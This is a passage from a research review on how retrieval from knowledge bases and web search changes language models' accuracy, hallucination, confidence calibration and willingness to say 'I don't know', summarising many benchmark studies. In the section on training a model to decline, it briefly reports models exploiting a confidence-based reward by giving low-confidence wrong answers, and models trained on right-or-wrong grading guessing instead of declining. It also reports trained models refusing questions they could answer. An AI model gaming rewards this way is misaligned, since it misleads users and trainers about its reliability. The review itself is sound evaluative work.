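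Kim and colleagues also tracked which necessary facts each answer included. If a fact appeared in a passage that the model cited, retrieval raised the chance that the answer included it, from 68.2% to 71.7% for GPT-4o and from 50.5% to 56.9% for Llama. If no passage contained the fact, retrieval lowered the chance, from 64.2% to 62.1% for GPT-4o and from 51.3% to 44.8% for Llama. The passages seem to have led the models to omit facts they would otherwise have included, so a gap in the collection can make an answer less complete than it would be without retrieval.

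Two changes reduced the loss of accuracy from retrieval. A filter trained on the experts' judgements discarded irrelevant passages, and the system used the model's first attempt at an answer as a new search query. On MedQA, a set of licensing exam questions, Llama scored 67.2% without retrieval, 66.0% with 16 passages, and 76.2% with 16 passages and both changes. GPT-4o did not improve on the three exams where it already scored between 86% and 93%, but it gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on two harder ones.

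The largest reported gain was 12 points, for Llama on an exam called MedMCQA, but retrieving 32 passages without either change had already produced 9.2 of those points. The 12-point gain is also the best result from six different numbers of passages, and a hospital would have to choose a number before knowing which worked best. Searching with the model's own first answer is also risky, because a wrong answer may lead the system to passages that seem to support it.

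In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested whether retrieving text from curated expert collections improves models' medical answers more than retrieving it from lay ones. They used five downloadable models and ten sets of medical questions. The expert collections were 16.2 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and passages from 18 medical textbooks. The lay collections came from Yahoo Answers, where anyone could reply, and HealthCareMagic, where doctors answered patients. In most settings, accuracy with expert and lay collections differed by less than two points, and neither did much better than no retrieval. On multiple-choice exams, the three smaller models did worse on average with every collection than without retrieval.

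There were two notable exceptions. PubMed helped clearly on BioASQ, a set of questions that experts had based on PubMed articles, so the collection was certain to suit the questions. The other exception is harder to explain. On MedQA, Llama 3.1 70B did about ten points better with Yahoo Answers than with the textbooks, but a model of similar size showed no such pattern:

| Collection | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
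|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 81.9% |
| PubMed abstracts | 90.8% | 81.6% |
| Medical textbooks | 81.1% | 83.5% |
| Yahoo Answers | 91.7% | 81.8% |
| HealthCareMagic | 80.5% | 85.8% |

Llama did well with one expert and one lay collection and badly with the other two, so the quality of the collections can't explain the difference. The details of a test can affect scores more than retrieval does. Without any retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.8% on MedQA in this study and 67.2% in Kim and colleagues' study.

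For questions with free-form answers, Nourbakhsh and colleagues relied mainly on ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. ROUGE-L is a poor measure of truth. If the reference is "She was born in Warsaw", the wrong answer "She was born in Kraków" scores 80% because four of its five words match, while the correct answer "The Polish capital" scores zero. Most of the models' scores were between 5% and 30%, with or without retrieval, and a difference of one point at that level could come from wording alone.

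These results don't show that curation is unimportant, because a better collection can't help much if the model makes little use of what it reads. Nourbakhsh and colleagues examined this with 100 yes/no/maybe research questions for which another model had judged the retrieved abstracts sufficient. With keyword search, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 41% without retrieval to 66%, while Qwen2.5 72B's fell from 38% to 35%. When the team mixed in 20 unrelated documents, Llama's accuracy fell to 26%, worse than random guessing among the three answers.

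### Graphs compared with text

A formal query to a knowledge graph avoids irrelevant passages because the graph returns only the values that match, but the model must first translate the question into a query. In *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less with Few-Shot Sequence-to-Sequence Semantic Parsing over Wikidata*, Silei Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a small Llama model to do this for Wikidata. They tested it on real questions that other researchers had collected for Freebase. The queries returned the right answer for 65% of the test questions and 76% of the questions used during development. With guesses from GPT-3 added, users got a useful answer to 96% of the development questions. The system labeled the guesses so that users could tell which answers came from Wikidata.

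*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani, 2026) reports a similar test with newer models. The test used 150 questions about drugs, genes and the brain, with correct answers taken from five knowledge graphs. Each model answered once from memory and once by writing a query that software ran on the graphs.

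The queries helped the strongest model most. On questions that required following several links, such as from a mental process to a brain region to a drug, GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 80% to 88%, while Llama 3's stayed at 55%. On simple questions, which needed only one link, every model gained two or three points. The weaker models usually wrote queries that the software could run, but those queries were often wrong. 87% of Llama 3's queries were valid, but only 72% returned the same result as the correct query. The rest of its valid queries could return real entries that didn't answer the question, much as the Data Commons software had returned the wrong statistics.

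The benchmark has several weaknesses. It treats agreement with the graphs as truth, though one of the five was built with the help of language models. The paper defines a hallucination as any claim absent from the graphs, so a true claim that the curators left out counts as one. It says that using the graphs reduced hallucination, but gives rates only for answers from memory (7% for GPT-5.1 and up to 30% for the others). Some scores can't be simple counts, since 95% of 50 questions is 47.5. They may be averages over several runs, but differences of two or three points should carry little weight.

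*CRAG*, a benchmark that Yang, Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes it possible to see what a graph adds to text. Its roughly 4,400 questions cover finance, sports, music, films and general knowledge. Some concern facts that change by the minute, and others contain a false assumption. The results for GPT-4 Turbo, in per cent, were:

| Material in the prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
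| None | 33.5 | 13.5 | 53.0 |
| Up to five web pages | 35.9 | 28.2 | 35.9 |
| The same pages plus graph results | 41.3 | 25.1 | 33.6 |
| Up to 50 web pages plus graph results | 43.6 | 30.1 | 26.3 |

When given web pages, GPT-4 Turbo answered many questions it would otherwise have declined, and most of the extra answers were wrong. Its score, calculated as right answers minus wrong ones, fell from 20 to about 8. Adding graph results raised the score to 16 by increasing right answers and reducing wrong ones. Adding more web pages increased both right and wrong answers. Measured by accuracy alone, the model would have appeared to improve at each step.

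This favours the graph, but the comparison was uneven because the graph results were added to the web pages, and CRAG's graph was built to contain material relevant to the questions. A company's graph might hold much less of what its customers ask about.

Retrieved text can make a model more accurate when the system checks each claim against it. Semnani, Yao and colleagues (2023) built *WikiChat*, a chatbot that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and also has the model draft a reply from memory. It splits the draft into claims, discards those the passages don't support, and writes the final reply from the remaining claims and the retrieved facts. In simulated conversations, 97.3% of its claims were accurate. Compared with GPT-4 alone, it was more accurate by 3.9 percentage points on popular subjects, 38.6 on obscure ones and 51 on recent events.

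The pattern fits the theory that the facts models lack are mostly rare or new. But the evaluators checked the claims against Wikipedia, which WikiChat, unlike GPT-4, could consult when answering. The large gap on recent events also depends on the age of GPT-4's training data, and a model with newer data would have scored higher without retrieval.

These tests support using a graph for questions about dates, quantities and links between named things, if the graph covers them and the model can write the query. Writing the query is still difficult for models, as Chenene and colleagues found with Wikidata.

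### Newer models with web search

Most of the models above date from 2024 or earlier. The best comparisons for newer models use web search, which covers far more material than a curated knowledge base, but that material is checked much less.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, tested two models that were among the strongest at the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode. Newer versions have since succeeded both. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Outside programming, the tested model has to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge then opens the source and reads it. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, the judge looks for invented software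 packages and functions, and a single one is enough to fail a response. The hallucination rates were:

| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

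Search halved Opus's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. It made no clear difference for Opus in programming or GPT-5.2 in law, where the small increases could be due to chance.

These hallucination rates include true claims with the wrong source, so they are not the share of false statements. A model without search has to cite from memory, which is difficult even when it can state the fact correctly. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.2 had much lower rates, giving incorrect information in 10.9% of responses without browsing and 5.8% with it. The questions and definitions differ, but search reduced the errors in both tests without eliminating them.

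Fan and colleagues distinguished two kinds of failure in the answers about research papers. With search, Opus cited a wrong or non-existent paper for 7% of claims, down from 39%, and GPT-5.2 for 6%, down from 28%. Claims that their source didn't support remained more common, at 30% for Opus and 52% for GPT-5.2. Search is good at confirming that a paper exists because many web pages repeat its title, but the details may appear only in the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, while Opus cited more encyclopedias, which are easier to read. This probably explains part of the difference between the two models.

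A bad claim is harder to catch when it links to a real paper, because someone has to read the paper to find an invented detail, whereas a reader can discover an invented paper by searching for its title. The automated judge also made mistakes on this harder task, agreeing with two human annotators on about 88% of the claims in a small sample.

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on separate skills, including answering from memory, answering with a search tool, and writing faithfully about a supplied document. Models differed much more on memory, where scores ranged from 16% to 76%, than on search, where they ranged from 60% to 84%. Claude Opus 4.5 was 46 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on memory but only 11 behind on search. This suggests that search can make up for much of what a model doesn't know. However, the memory and search tests used different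 questions, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't show the effect of search, and differences in difficulty may also have affected the spread.

Cheng and colleagues mention one direct comparison. They took simple questions and replaced the name in each with a description, so a question about John Lennon's birthplace became one about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. The Gemini models of the time answered 30% of these correctly without search and 38% with it. The gain was small because a model first had to work out whom to search for.

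Models that get better at finding facts do not always get better at reporting them faithfully. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search questions and 35% fewer on the memory questions. But on answers based on a supplied document, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74%, the highest of all 15 models. Tamber, Bao and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, also report that models often add unsupported claims or contradict the text even when it is relevant. The models in these tests already had the right material, so better search would not have helped.

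### What separates the gains from the losses

Retrieval can correct a wrong answer, but it can also spoil a right one. Suppose that a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly on its own. If retrieval corrects a share *r* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × s

GPT-4o scored 92% on MedQA. If retrieval corrected half of its wrong answers but made 5% of its right answers wrong, it would gain 4 points and lose 4.6. Llama 3.1 8B scored 14% on the hardest exam. If retrieval corrected a tenth of its wrong answers but made half of its right answers wrong, it would gain 8.6 points and lose 7, so its score would still rise.

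Differences in the models' prior knowledge explain much of the disagreement between the studies. The large gains came where the models had little prior knowledge, such as county statistics for Gemma and recent events for GPT-4. The losses came mainly on medical exams, which cover well-known material that appears often in training data. HalluHard partly fits this pattern. Opus made the most errors on research papers and medical guidelines and gained the most there, but it gained nothing in programming, its best subject. GPT-5.2 fits less well because it started with nearly the same error rate in law and programming but improved only in programming.

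The share of wrong answers that retrieval corrects depends first on whether the collection contains the answer. Do Rosario and colleagues tested commercial RAG products with documents that contained the answers to nearly every question, and retrieval removed most of the wrong answers. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the passages supported only a third of the necessary facts. An organisation that tests a system on questions written from its own documents will get a result closer to that of the first study, even if its customers' questions are more like those in the second.

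Retrieval turns more right answers into wrong ones when more irrelevant material reaches the model and when the model is worse at ignoring it. Filtering reduces the irrelevant material, and newer models may be better at ignoring what remains. GPT-4o's statements were almost as accurate with irrelevant passages as with relevant ones, unlike Llama's. More capable models make fewer errors for retrieval to correct, but they are also less easily misled and write better queries. These effects may cancel out for everyday facts, but better models should gain more from a good collection when the facts are recent or obscure, because no model is certain to have learned them.

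Choosing between knowledge bases should therefore start from the questions people ask and the mistakes the model makes on them. A knowledge base can add only a little accuracy if the model already knows its facts, however well checked they are. A less carefully checked one may add a lot if it covers what the model lacks. Errors copied from the knowledge base matter more when the gain is smaller. If 3% of the entries are wrong, copying them would take away little of the 51 points that WikiChat gained on recent events, but it could cancel the three points that GPT-5.1 gained on simple graph questions. The test would still have shown an improvement, because the graphs were also the answer key and the copied errors would have been marked correct.

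## Experiments on confidence and on saying "I don't know"

A knowledge base can raise a model's accuracy without improving its ability to detect when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers test that ability by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy and recording how often it declines to answer. They also need to know whether the retrieved material contained an answer, because higher confidence is justified when it did.

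### Whether the passages contain an answer

A passage can be about the right subject without answering the question, so *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls retrieved material sufficient only if it supports a plausible answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives an example from the same project. A popular story traces the "Page Not Found" error code to Room 404 in a famous laboratory, and the question asks which laboratory. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, but one about how typing mistakes and deleted pages cause 404 errors is not, because it doesn't help identify the laboratory.

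Ambiguous or contradictory material is also insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

A plausible answer has to be of the right kind, such as a place when the question asks for a birthplace, but it doesn't have to be true. The CERN passage counts as sufficient even though the story about Room 404 is a myth. An entry that wrongly gave Kraków as Marie Curie's birthplace would also count. Sufficiency measures coverage, so it can't reveal a false entry.

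Because the definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, software can apply it while a system is in use. Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition, one worked example, a question and the retrieved text, and asked it whether the text was sufficient. On 115 cases chosen for their difficulty and labelled by hand, Gemini's answers matched 93% of the labels. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 87% to 96%. Without the worked example, Gemini's answers matched 87% of the labels.

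The team then used this automatic rater on three sets of questions. One set, MuSiQue, has questions that require combining two to four facts, and each question comes with 20 passages. The rater labeled the passages insufficient for 55% of the sampled MuSiQue questions.

### Fewer abstentions and more answers

Retrieval made all three commercial models in the study less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Gemini surely knew some of the answers, so its 100% abstention rate without retrieval is a poor measure of its knowledge. The retrieval prompt instructed models to answer only from the search results. If the closed-book prompt was similar, a model with no search results could have declined every question just by following instructions.

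Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of text alone makes a model more confident. Rashtchian and Juan report that Google's Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without any passages and to 66.1% when the passages were insufficient. The two figures may not be fully comparable, because the questions with insufficient passages were probably harder than average. But the models could have declined those questions, and all of them often gave a wrong answer instead. When the passages were insufficient, Claude declined more often than the other models and also gave fewer right answers.

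A fall in abstention is not a fault in itself, since retrieval is supposed to let a model answer questions it couldn't answer before. The results for two smaller models show how much the outcome can vary. Each cell gives the percentage without retrieval, then with it:

| Model and questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MuSiQue | 2.8 → 19.6 | 20.8 → 26.8 | 76.4 → 53.6 |
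| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 18.8 → 36.8 | 24.2 → 22.8 | 57.0 → 40.4 |
| Mistral 3 7B, MuSiQue | 6.6 → 28.8 | 63.6 → 59.4 | 29.8 → 11.8 |
| Mistral 3 7B, HotpotQA | 32.0 → 46.6 | 60.4 → 44.2 | 7.6 → 9.2 |

Right answers rose in every row. Wrong answers rose in the first row, barely changed in the second and fell in the other two. On HotpotQA, Mistral had rarely declined to answer, so its additional right answers mostly replaced wrong ones. Llama had declined most questions, so its additional answers mostly replaced abstentions, and some of those answers were wrong.

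Whether Llama's change on MuSiQue was an improvement depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Per 100 questions, it gave 16.8 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones. By the threshold rule, that is an improvement if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 2.8 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 74%. GPT-4 Turbo's change when given web pages in the CRAG benchmark would be an improvement only if the penalty were less than about a sixth of a point.

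All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The more recent products that Do Rosario and colleagues tested differed widely in how often they answered questions that their documents didn't cover. Retrieval therefore doesn't inevitably make a model answer whenever there is text in the prompt, but a buyer can't assume that a newer product won't do this.

### Confidence with relevant and irrelevant passages

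In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's confidence changes with the number of relevant passages. They tested Llama in English and Qwen in Chinese, mainly in versions with about 7 billion parameters, on factual questions that a single passage could answer. The team searched for irrelevant passages that resembled the question, which made them hard to dismiss.

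The team measured a model's confidence in several ways. The simplest was to ask the model how confident it was. Another was to have it answer 16 times and take the share of answers that agreed. They scored these confidence estimates with the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 0, and a model that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25.

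| Passages in the prompt | English, stated | English, agreement | Chinese, stated | Chinese, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.445 | 0.127 | 0.477 | 0.250 |
| 10 irrelevant | 0.139 | 0.192 | 0.441 | 0.261 |
| 1 relevant, 9 irrelevant | 0.208 | 0.026 | 0.119 | 0.078 |
| 1 relevant, 19 irrelevant | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.075 |

One relevant passage among ten improved every score in the table compared with no passages, and adding ten more irrelevant passages did not worsen the scores. When all the passages were irrelevant, confidence based on agreement became less accurate, but stated confidence became more accurate. Two other measures, based on similarity among the 16 answers, got worse even with a relevant passage. Whether retrieval improves calibration therefore depends partly on how a system measures confidence.

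A model's Brier score can improve without the model getting better at recognizing when it might be wrong. Suppose a model states 95% confidence whatever it reads. If retrieval raises its accuracy from 50% to 95%, its Brier score improves from 0.45 to 0.05. Some of the improvement with a relevant passage probably happened this way, because accuracy rose to match confidence that had been too high.

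The scores also leave out questions that the model declined to answer, and irrelevant passages made it decline far more often. With no passages, Qwen declined 8 of 300 questions, judging by the percentages in the paper. With ten irrelevant passages, it declined 54 of the 152 questions that it could answer from memory and 55 of the 148 that it couldn't. Because these rates are so similar, a refusal gave almost no information about whether Qwen knew the answer. Its correct answers fell from 120 to 32.

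"I don't know" is misleading when the model can answer correctly from memory. A system that finds nothing useful in its knowledge base could reply "The documents don't answer this" and then, if its operator allows, give an answer labelled as coming from memory. The user would learn about the gap in the knowledge base without being misled about what the model can answer.

Unhelpful text can also distort confidence when the right passage is present. Liu and colleagues gave two models with 8 billion parameters a passage containing the answer, either alone or with two others that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. Adding unrelated passages, or passages on the subject that didn't answer the question, raised the models' average stated confidence. Contradictory passages left confidence about the same but increased the expected calibration error the most, by 32% for one model and 35% for the other.

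Confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The score for how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fell by about 9% for one model and 16% for the other, and unrelated passages did nearly as much harm as contradictory ones. These results fit the hypothesis that curated knowledge bases make models differently wrong, but the models were small, and larger ones may be less affected by such passages.

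### Graphs and partial evidence

A model can be badly overconfident even when its facts come from a knowledge graph, which supplies cleaner material than a text search. In *When to Trust*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 on questions about films and on real search queries, with facts from knowledge graphs in the prompt. The calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. In the worst case, GPT-3.5 was right on only 3% of the questions, so its average confidence must have been about 94%. The study has no comparison without the graph, so it can't show that the graph caused the overconfidence.

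Their remedy is to ask the model for three answers. After the first, the system tells the model to assume that its answer was wrong because the retrieved facts were poor, and asks for a new one. It then asks again, this time telling the model to assume that it used the facts badly. A final prompt merges identical answers and assigns each a probability equal to its share of the three. The paper also describes a score for each answer's stability, but the prompt assigns the same probabilities in every condition, so the score should never affect the choice and the method is in practice a vote among the three answers.

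The vote reduced the calibration error to between 0.055 and 0.24. Accuracy rose as well, from 3% to 82% in GPT-3.5's worst case. Most of that rise did not depend on the two "assume you were wrong" prompts, because accuracy was still 79% when the team removed both. In the same test, the prompts lowered the calibration error from 0.21 to 0.11. The method requires several calls to the model for each question.

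Material that answers only part of a question poses a different risk. To name the country where a film director's mother was born, a model needs to identify the director, then the mother, then her birthplace. If the knowledge base supplies only the director's name, the model may fill in the rest from memory and sound sure of it. Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, reports that confident errors on such questions increase when the model is given one confirmed fact, then disappear as it is given more.

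The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 160 three-step questions. Software estimated how confident each answer sounded by counting hedging phrases and names. Lathkar recorded whether retrieval from a knowledge graph would have produced a better answer. The score is the probability that an answer that retrieval would have improved sounded more confident than one it would not have improved, so a score above 0.5 means a confident tone was misleading. The score was 0.613 with no confirmed facts, 0.656 with one, 0.595 with two and 0.536 with all three.

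The fall at the end is unsurprising, since a model that has every fact has little left to guess. The rise from 0.613 to 0.656 is weak evidence because it is about as large as the standard error of a single score with 160 questions. Questions with two or four steps showed no rise. Lathkar proposes a law that predicts how many facts produce the effect, but a pattern found in one of three cases is weak support for it.

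In Lathkar's comparison of models, a confident tone was most misleading in the most capable one. On the three-step questions, the score was 0.582 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.702 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.731 for Opus 4.6. The comparison deserves a larger follow-up, because if the result holds more widely, a company that upgrades its model may get fewer errors, but ones that are harder to notice. Lathkar also tried telling the model how many of the facts it had and asking it to express doubt about the rest. Lathkar reports that this lowered the score from 0.656 to 0.538, but the first figure is Sonnet's and the second is GPT-4o's. GPT-4o scored 0.564 without the instruction, so the improvement was small.

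### Experts' confidence as part of the record

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found a much larger benefit from retrieval. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) label many statements as low, medium, high or very high confidence, based on the evidence and the degree of expert agreement. The researchers removed the labels from 300 statements and asked models to supply them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the original label for 48.7% of statements from memory and 89.3% with web search. Three educated people without expertise in climate science had matched 36.2%.

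Search raised the accuracy of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash to 88.3%, but longer reasoning did not produce a similar gain. A little reasoning raised accuracy from 41.7% to 45.0%, but more reasoning reduced it to 35.7%, and the model increasingly overstated the experts' confidence.

Copying could also explain the search result. The IPCC prints the label in brackets directly after each statement, and its reports are online, so a model that searched for the statement could have found the label there. The paper reports no check for this. Blocking the IPCC's reports from the search, or using statements that had not yet been published, would show whether Gemini was assessing the evidence or looking up the answer.

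Calibration usually means how closely a model's confidence in its own answers matches how often they are right. The test instead compares Gemini's estimate with the experts' confidence in a claim, so a model could reproduce every IPCC label and still be overconfident about its answers on other subjects.

Even if Gemini copied the labels, the result is useful to curators because it means a model can pick up a rating experts have attached to a statement. Drug guidelines often grade their evidence, and Wikidata's ranks serve a similar purpose more crudely. But these ratings are curators' judgements, and the model will repeat any that are wrong.

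### Gates that withhold doubtful answers

The simplest use of a sufficiency check, declining to answer whenever the retrieved material is insufficient, would discard many correct answers. The models that Joren and colleagues tested were right on 35% to 62% of such questions. Sometimes a model had learned the answer in training, or combined a fact from the text with one it had learned. On yes-or-no questions, a guess is right about half the time.

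Joren and colleagues therefore built a gate that combines sufficiency with the model's own confidence:

1. The model answers the question and estimates the probability that it is right. Open models give 20 answers and then judge repeatedly whether they are correct. Commercial models, which cost more to query, give their two likeliest answers with a probability for each.
2. A second model with 24 billion parameters labels the retrieved material as sufficient or insufficient.
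3. A simple statistical formula, fitted on questions with known answers, turns the estimate and the label into a risk that the answer is wrong.
4. The system declines if the risk is above a limit that the operator chooses.

The benefit of adding sufficiency varied. Compared with a gate that used confidence alone, it raised the share of correct answers among those given by more than 10 percentage points at some settings for Gemma on HotpotQA, and by more than 5 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It did not help Gemma on MuSiQue, where the fitted formula gave sufficiency no weight. The gate needs a second model and a set of questions with known answers, and a stricter limit leaves more users without an answer. But the operator can change the limit without retraining anything, so a hospital and a trivia app could use the same system with different limits.

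This gate has only two options, giving the answer or declining. Zhou and colleagues add a third, ignoring the retrieved passages. Their system measures the model's uncertainty with and without the passages to estimate whether the model can answer correctly on its own or from the passages. Declining becomes an option only if neither seems to be the case.

They tested this in the hard case where all ten passages were irrelevant, counting both right answers and justified refusals as good outcomes. An ordinary confidence limit produced 44% good outcomes but made the model refuse 77% of the questions it could have answered. With the extra option, good outcomes rose to 52% and wrongful refusals fell to 28%. However, the system has to generate many more answers for each question, because it samples the model both with and without the passages.

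### Selecting passages with confidence in mind

Other methods act earlier, when the system selects passages. In *Reliable Decision‑Making via Calibration‑Oriented Retrieval‑Augmented Generation*, Jang, Cho and colleagues (2025) argue that the passage most relevant to a question doesn't always lead a person to a well-judged decision. Their method, CalibRAG, uses a trained forecasting function to estimate how likely a decision based on the retrieved material is to be right. They report better accuracy and calibration than with other methods on several datasets. According to the 2024 preprint, the drawback is the work needed to create synthetic training examples and train the function.

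Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cut-off from past cases. They take questions whose source document is known, retrieve ten passages for each, and record the search score of every passage that comes from the right document. They set the cut-off at the score that 90% of these correct passages reach. For a new question, the system keeps only the passages that reach the cut-off.

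If the new questions resemble the old ones, about 90% of the correct passages retrieved will score above the cut-off. The paper also describes the guarantee as a 90% chance that a passage above the cut-off comes from the right source, but the procedure doesn't establish that. If irrelevant passages often have high scores, most of them will pass too. A passage from the right source can also contain a false statement.

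The guarantee also fails if the search rarely finds the right passage, because the cut-off is then based on a few unrepresentative cases. Geissler and colleagues suggest checking the share of questions with at least one accepted passage, which should be close to 90%. On two sets of financial questions, it was 76% and 61%.

The filter's effect on Llama 3's answers followed this pattern. A judge model rated the answers for consistency on 13 sets of questions. With the filter, scores rose on nine sets, by up to 6.5 percentage points, and fell on four. The largest losses, of 10 and 16 points, were on the two financial sets. Because the filter can remove passages that a model needs, a company could run the same check on its own questions before turning the filter on.

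### Training a model to decline

Examples of "I don't know" are not enough to teach a model when to say it. Joren and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions with retrieved passages. In 400 cases where the passages were insufficient, they replaced the correct answer with "I don't know". After training, the model declined to answer 39% of questions, down from 54%, and its wrong answers rose from 27% to 36%. The 1,600 ordinary examples apparently influenced it more than the 400 "I don't know" examples.

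The effect also depends on the training prompts. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen to decline questions that it couldn't answer from memory. After training on prompts without passages, the model refused 68% of the questions it knew when given ten irrelevant passages, up from 36%. Including irrelevant passages in the training prompts reduced this to 27%. But that model also learned to disregard useful passages. When one of the ten contained the answer, its correct answers fell from 259 of 300 to 193, and it declined 69 questions that it could have answered from that passage.

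Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and receives rewards for them, allows finer distinctions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, let a model answer each training question several times, with five Wikipedia passages in the prompt, and reward each reply as follows:

right answer: 1 − 0.5 × (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −1 − 0.5 × c²

"I don't know": 0.5 × (2q − 1)

Here c is the model's confidence, calculated from the average probability it gave to the words it wrote. A wrong answer loses about 1.4 points at 90% confidence and about 1.02 at 20%. Because a wrong answer always loses at least one point, a model can't gain by giving a wrong answer with low confidence, which is how models in an earlier experiment exploited such rewards.

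q is the estimated probability that the model gets this question right less than half the time. If the model answers six times and gets one right, q is about 0.94, and "I don't know" earns 0.44 points. If it gets five right, q is about 0.06, and "I don't know" loses 0.44 points. The model therefore learns to decline questions it usually gets wrong and answer those it usually gets right.

The percentages below are for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, calculated from the scores in the paper. All four versions received the same passages.

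| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told to decline if unsure | 27.5 | 36.6 | 36.0 |
| Trained with 1 for right, 0 for anything else | 49.5 | 50.5 | 0.1 |
| Trained with 1 for right, 0 for declining, −1 for wrong | 33.7 | 19.4 | 46.9 |
| CalibraRL | 26.5 | 12.1 | 61.4 |

In the second row, the model almost entirely stopped declining to answer, which supports the argument of Kalai and colleagues that right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing. CalibraRL gave nearly as many right answers as the untrained model and only a third as many wrong ones, so it had become much better at declining when it would have been wrong. Compared with the simpler reward in the third row, it gave about 7 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones per 100 questions, so it is better only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

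Training also reduced calibration error from 0.318 to 0.193 on the questions the model still answered, although the gain was much smaller on one of the other two question sets. The improvement doesn't always carry over to new kinds of question. A model trained on trivia still gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

Liu and colleagues trained models to state their confidence more accurately. Their method, NOVA, has the model judge each passage, then the set as a whole, and then give an answer with its confidence as a percentage. If passages conflict or none helps, the model should rely on its memory and state the confidence it would have had without them. The team trained a model on about 2,000 of its own responses, keeping only those in which it had judged the passages correctly and its confidence was close to the truth.

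Across four small models, NOVA lowered the average calibration error from 0.41 to 0.30. Putting the same rules in the prompt without any training achieved about half of this reduction, but it made confidence slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, while training made it better. Accuracy held steady or improved in three of the four models. An error of 0.30 is still large, and the rule about conflicts can lead to a wrong answer when a fact has changed. If an old passage and a new one name different prime ministers, a model that relies on its memory may choose the old name.

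### When retrieval gives confidence a better basis

Calibration with a knowledge base depends heavily on coverage. Suppose a system always states 90% confidence, and is right 90% of the time when it finds a relevant passage and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If it finds one for 90% of questions, its accuracy is 84% and its calibration error is 0.06. If it finds one for 60% of questions, its accuracy is 66% and its calibration error is 0.24. In both cases, the system's stated confidence is the same whether or not it has found a passage. A vendor who tests a product on questions that its documents cover well can therefore report good calibration that disappears when customers ask about other topics.

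To be well calibrated in both cases, the system would have to lower its confidence to 30% when it found nothing relevant. Models don't do this reliably on their own. Small ones often became more confident after reading irrelevant text, and most of the models in these experiments answered many questions without sufficient material. The improvement with a relevant passage is real and useful to users, but it comes more from better answers than from better judgement.

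Retrieval gives a model a better basis for its confidence when the system ties that confidence to what the search found. A sufficiency check, training that penalises confident errors, and experts' ratings stored with the entries all do this. Each method requires more computing, withholds some right answers or takes up curators' time.

Most of these methods protect against missing or irrelevant material, but not against incorrect material. An entry that wrongly gives Kraków as Marie Curie's birthplace is relevant, sufficient and from the expected source, so it would pass the sufficiency check and the conformal filter.

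## Experiments with false, outdated or conflicting entries

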